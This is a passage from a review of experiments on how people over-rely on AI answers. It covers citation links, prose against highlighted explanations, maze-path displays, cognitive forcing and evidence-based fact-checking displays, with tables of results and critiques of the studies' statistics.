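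Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), by moving the mouse over a citation's number to see the link's address. People who checked tended to give lower ratings, but this does not show that checking reduced their trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it.

The evidence on random citations is harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust. But people rated answers with random citations significantly lower than those with relevant ones, and when they had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73). People looked at so few links that it is surprising random ones lowered ratings. Some participants may have found one irrelevant link and doubted every later answer, or the groups may have differed by chance.

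Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers that Google's AI had given to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines for adults. Some saw the answers with reference links and others without. Among those who saw links, the researchers varied whether the references were valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented).

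Reference links significantly increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer. The increase was the same whether or not the links were valid, and it was larger among people with less education. In a sample this large, even a small effect can be statistically significant. But the result fits Ding and colleagues' finding that most people never look at where a link leads.

Li and Aral also tested colour. Some participants saw orange highlights on parts of the answer where the AI's confidence was low, and others also saw green highlights where it was high. Li and Aral found that highlighting reduced trust and willingness to share. They conclude that this happens whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no version had only green highlights, so the orange ones could explain the whole effect.

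Made-up approval ratings also changed people's trust. The researchers displayed a random figure as the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful. Trust rose when the figure was between 65% and 95%, and fell when it was between 5% and 35%.

Both citation studies measured trust, not decisions. Many of Li and Aral's questions were about political debates and had no agreed answer, and Ding and colleagues did not score the chatbot's answers. The results therefore show that people respond to the presence of links, but not how many more wrong answers the links would lead them to accept.

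### Prose against highlights for fake reviews

Few studies have directly compared prose explanations with highlights. Naveed and colleagues showed participants both beside each of six product reviews and asked them to compare the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (prose much better). Participants mostly preferred prose.

| Quality | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
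| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The effect size d is the average score divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Scores in the top five rows were so closely correlated that participants may have been expressing one general preference, which means the rows are not five separate findings.

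Prose explanations had an advantage in this task. One review described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The prose explanation described this contradiction, and readers could check it for themselves. As with the LSAT questions, highlights could not have shown this, and several participants found the highlights arbitrary.

The explanations differed in content as well as format. The highlights came from a classifier trained to detect fake reviews. ChatGPT wrote the prose from prompts based on clues that people had mentioned in interviews, and the researchers did not intend it to describe the classifier's reasoning. Prose that names the clues people already look for has an advantage in a test of which explanation they like.

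The experiment also did not measure whether prose helps people decide. Participants did not have to classify the reviews, and "help with the decision" recorded only their opinion. The AI was right about all six reviews, so nobody could be misled by a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. Persuasiveness counted in favour of prose, but it would be a drawback whenever the AI was wrong. A fair test would include the AI's mistakes and compare how often people accepted them with each format. It could also include the combination several participants asked for, a short written explanation with a few highlights on the words it refers to.

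## Displays designed to make people check

People sometimes accept an AI's mistake because catching it would take more effort than it seems worth. Designers can make errors easier to see, interrupt people before they accept an answer, or show evidence without the AI's verdict. Experiments have found some benefit from each approach, but the drawbacks can outweigh it when the AI is usually right.

### Red paths through a maze

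*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of doing a task or checking the AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. This is the same trade-off as in Holstein and colleagues' formula. If checking an explanation is as hard as doing the task, the explanation saves no effort and should not reduce over-reliance. The researchers suggest that this is why explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. People could easily judge a review's sentiment without highlights, and the explanations of LSAT answers took a lot of effort to work through.

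To test this account, the researchers needed a task whose difficulty they could control, so they showed people mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. Each display added something different to the suggestion.

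| Display | Added to the suggested exit |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Written directions | A list of steps beside the maze, such as "left, up, right" |
| Red path | The AI's route, drawn on the maze |
| Incomplete path | The red route, stopping where it crossed a wall |
| Red and blue path | The red route, turning blue after it crossed a wall |

Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People practised with feedback on their answers, then worked without it.

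The paper shows most over-reliance rates only in charts, but it gives estimated differences between the displays. These appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, they convert to the odds ratios below, where 1 means no difference.

| Comparison | Mazes | Ratio of the odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only against red path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
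| Answer only against red path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Answer only against red path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions against red path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions against red path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Reward of 1 cent against 50 cents | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

A ratio of 5.7 would mean, for example, that the red path cut over-reliance from 50% to about 15%. The red path clearly helped on hard mazes, where tracing a route takes much less work than finding one. People could solve easy mazes about as quickly as they could check the path. The result for medium mazes is too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a large one.

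Written directions gave the same route but did no better than the answer alone at any level of difficulty. They also did not increase over-reliance, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting just by being there.

The reward experiment varied the payment for a right answer instead of the effort of checking. Each of its 114 participants solved some hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer and others for 50 cents, and accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. If someone expects the AI to be wrong on one maze in five, checking is worth at most 0.2 cents a maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. At the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earned those amounts in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds. Nobody can check a hard maze in 0.6 seconds, so anyone who checked one for 1 cent must have had another motive, and a few participants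 said they enjoyed the mazes.

In a last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation as well as the AI's answer. Out of 100 credits, they gave up 18.6 more for the red path than for written directions, a difference of just under two cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that people weigh costs and benefits. The result does not show that people paid in order to check the answer, because someone who meant to accept it anyway might also pay for a reassuring red line.

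### Why the blue path worked

Nobody who saw the red and blue path accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people used this display, and each saw three AI errors, so the result is less conclusive than it sounds. Even if 18% of all users would accept at least one error, a group of 15 would have a 5% chance of including none of them. The researchers also recruited this group after the others, so the comparison was not randomised.

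Even so, the result is easy to explain, because blue appeared only when the AI was wrong. A participant could catch every error by noticing the colour, without tracing the route. Like counting highlights, this is a shortcut based on a surface feature, but here it gives the right answer.

Sentiment highlights come from the model and mostly repeat its answer, whereas the blue section depends on where the maze's walls are, not on the AI. Greying out irrelevant words, or adding a second colour when the AI is unsure, can suggest that an answer is weak but can't prove it wrong.

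The blue path is a limited model for real tools, because software that can detect a crossed wall could reject the answer without anyone looking at the colours. Such a display is more useful where software can check only part of an answer, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, and a person has to judge the rest. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few ways to produce explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

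### Deciding first, waiting or asking

If a designer cannot make checking easier, another option is to make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and psychologists call such interruptions cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with an AI that gave advice about food:

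- People chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. The AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Two comparison displays showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

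| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the carbohydrate source, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance on the source | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Over-reliance on the whole decision | – | 30% | 26% |

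Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient to remove, from 64% to 48%. Over-reliance for the whole decision fell from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. When the AI was wrong, people given cognitive forcing were still much worse at finding the source than people who had no AI. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show which one designers should choose.

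On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the immediate explanations (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and liked them less (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. Across all the designs, people who gave higher ratings for trust and preference did worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because people dislike demanding designs, or because trusting people both rate a system highly and accept its mistakes.

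Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that the high group benefited more, but their evidence for this is mixed.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Found the source when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Over-reliance on the source | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
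| Whole decision right when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Preference (out of 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

Each arrow shows the change from immediate explanations to cognitive forcing. Both groups became significantly better at finding the source. The fall in over-reliance and the rise in right decisions were significant only in the high group, the people who enjoy thinking. This does not establish a difference between the groups, because the researchers did not test for one directly. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

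More recent evidence suggests that cognitive forcing does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among participants with low need for cognition. Asking for a decision first also does not guarantee that people will examine the explanation afterwards; Spillner and colleagues' participants often barely looked at it.

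### ChatGPT against Wikipedia

A display can also leave out the AI's verdict and give people the material to reach their own. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with showing the AI's verdict. Eighty people, 16 in each group, judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be as deceptive as possible, using facts from Wikipedia.

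One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. A third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), which was given those paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and a fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation.

| Display | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
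|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with paragraphs (73%), and both were far higher than with the claim alone (59%). But people shown explanations accepted 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. They would have been right 78% of the time if they had accepted every verdict, so their own judgement did not improve their accuracy on average.

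People who caught a wrong explanation often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could catch this without knowing anything about Hughes, but had to read the explanation as well as the verdict.

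Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not clearly help. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants' accuracy was 43% with both and 35% with the explanation alone. The paper's introduction calls this a significant reduction in over-reliance, but its results section reports no significant difference (p = 0.15). With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

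How much the evidence helps also depends on the search that finds it. The ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim in 81.5% of cases. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people shown the paragraphs did worse too. The paragraphs also made people more confident than the explanations did, even when their answers were wrong.

### Ten displays for doubtful sentences

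*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2025, divided an AI fact-check into finer parts. Participants had help from an AI that searched the web as they judged sentences from real answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The next table uses the study's example, a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C.

| Part of the fact-check | Example |
|---|---|
| Search results | Web pages found for "strawberries good source of vitamin C" |
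| Evidence | Quotations saying that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | An explanation of how the quotations support the sentence |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

Software confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, received different combinations of these parts, no help, or two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

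The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, less often than people working alone. The figure of about 45% in the table below can be calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
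| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people the AI's search results and evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but people then accepted about 55% of its wrong verdicts. People working alone reached the same wrong verdicts 38.5% of the time.

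A verdict with a confidence figure also caused significant over-reliance, even without any reasoning. The effect of a verdict alone was close to significant. The opposing fact-checks neither misled people nor helped them. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and the researchers suspect that people ignored them. Search results without selected quotations made no difference either, so selecting the quotations seems to have been what helped.

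The advantage of evidence is uncertain. It was the only one of nine displays that did significantly better than no help (p = 0.023), but a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below 0.006, which this result does not meet. Evidence also did not differ significantly from most of the other displays.

Evidence stopped helping as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people working alone scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, and seeing evidence made no significant difference. The complete fact-check, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. A display that helps beginners may therefore make experienced users less accurate.

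A bonus did not reduce over-reliance here, unlike in the maze experiment. Some participants could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus made people slower, and those working alone became more accurate on sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4% without the bonus). But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than people working alone. The type of bonus may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The maze experiment paid for every right answer, while a target of 80% may have seemed out of reach to people who were right about 70% of the time. Checking a sentence is also much harder than following a red line to a wall, so people can try harder and still get it wrong.

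### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two boxes they could open to see the evidence it had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. Both explanations quoted passages from the evidence. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

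| | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Share who opened both boxes for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People in all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, with a d′ of roughly 1.0.

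They also opened the evidence far more often than Ding and colleagues' participants checked citations. Almost two thirds opened both boxes for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Warren and colleagues suggest that people looked more often because the evidence was on the same screen, and perhaps because fact-checking seemed important. People who had an explanation opened fewer boxes, so some evidently used it instead of the evidence.

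This is compatible with the over-reliance in the two earlier fact-checking studies, which made a different comparison. Si and colleagues and the Google DeepMind researchers compared people who saw a verdict with people who did not. Warren and colleagues showed everyone a verdict and varied only the explanation, so they could not detect over-reliance caused by the verdict itself. They also had no group without evidence, so they could not measure how much the evidence helped.

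The answer options may also have made a difference. Someone who doubted the AI could choose more research, which is easier than declaring a claim true when the AI has called it false. In the other two studies, people had to give their own verdict on almost every item.

Quoting the evidence is probably not enough to prevent over-reliance. The Google DeepMind tool's reasoning also cited evidence quoted on the same screen, yet people using it accepted more wrong verdicts than people working alone. In both that study and Si and colleagues' experiment, people did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when they saw its verdict with the evidence than when they saw the evidence alone.

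### Lost right answers, extra time and new cues

Any remedy that makes people reject more wrong answers risks making them reject more right ones. Buçinca and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for meals that the AI got right, but their other figures imply that people identified the carbohydrate source in about 72% of those meals with immediate explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. The next table compares the fact-checking displays in the same way. Its last column assumes that people's behaviour would stay the same if the AI's accuracy changed.

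| Change of display | Change when AI is right | Change when AI is wrong | Lowers overall accuracy if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| From immediate explanation to cognitive forcing | −5 points | +19 points | 79% of the time |
| From ChatGPT's explanation to Wikipedia paragraphs | −8 points | +19 points | 70% of the time |
| From complete fact-check without confidence to search results and evidence | −7 points | +19 points | 74% of the time |

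The thresholds are rough, because each depends on small differences between groups. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the thresholds rise to between 92% and 95%. These remedies therefore suit cases where the AI is often wrong or its mistakes do a lot of damage. The Google DeepMind researchers applied this logic by using the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sending only the doubtful sentences to people. This combination was right 91.3% of the time when people had evidence and 89.3% when they did not, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The people with evidence may have had more practice, which could account for some of their advantage.

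Checking also takes time. Si and colleagues' participants needed 2.5 minutes per claim with paragraphs and 1.0 minute with an explanation. Over 100 claims, using paragraphs instead of explanations would add about two and a half hours. People would catch about four more of ChatGPT's errors but reject about six more of its correct verdicts. In the Google DeepMind study, people took longer with every display than when working alone, and longest with unfiltered search results. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second delay would add six and a half minutes of waiting over 13 meals, although people could use that time to think.

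People can take shortcuts with evidence too. Ten Wikipedia paragraphs contained about 1,900 words. To read them all in 2.5 minutes, a person would have to read about 750 words a minute, roughly three times an ordinary reading speed, so most people must have skipped large parts. The display highlighted keywords, and one participant described reaching a judgement by summarising the highlighted areas.

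In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Because the researchers had chosen claims on which the AI was right equally often at both levels, the certainty figure was no help in deciding whether to accept the verdict. They had also removed the sources' names to avoid bias, but participants tried to guess each source's reliability from the writing, and some put more trust in passages that contained statistics.
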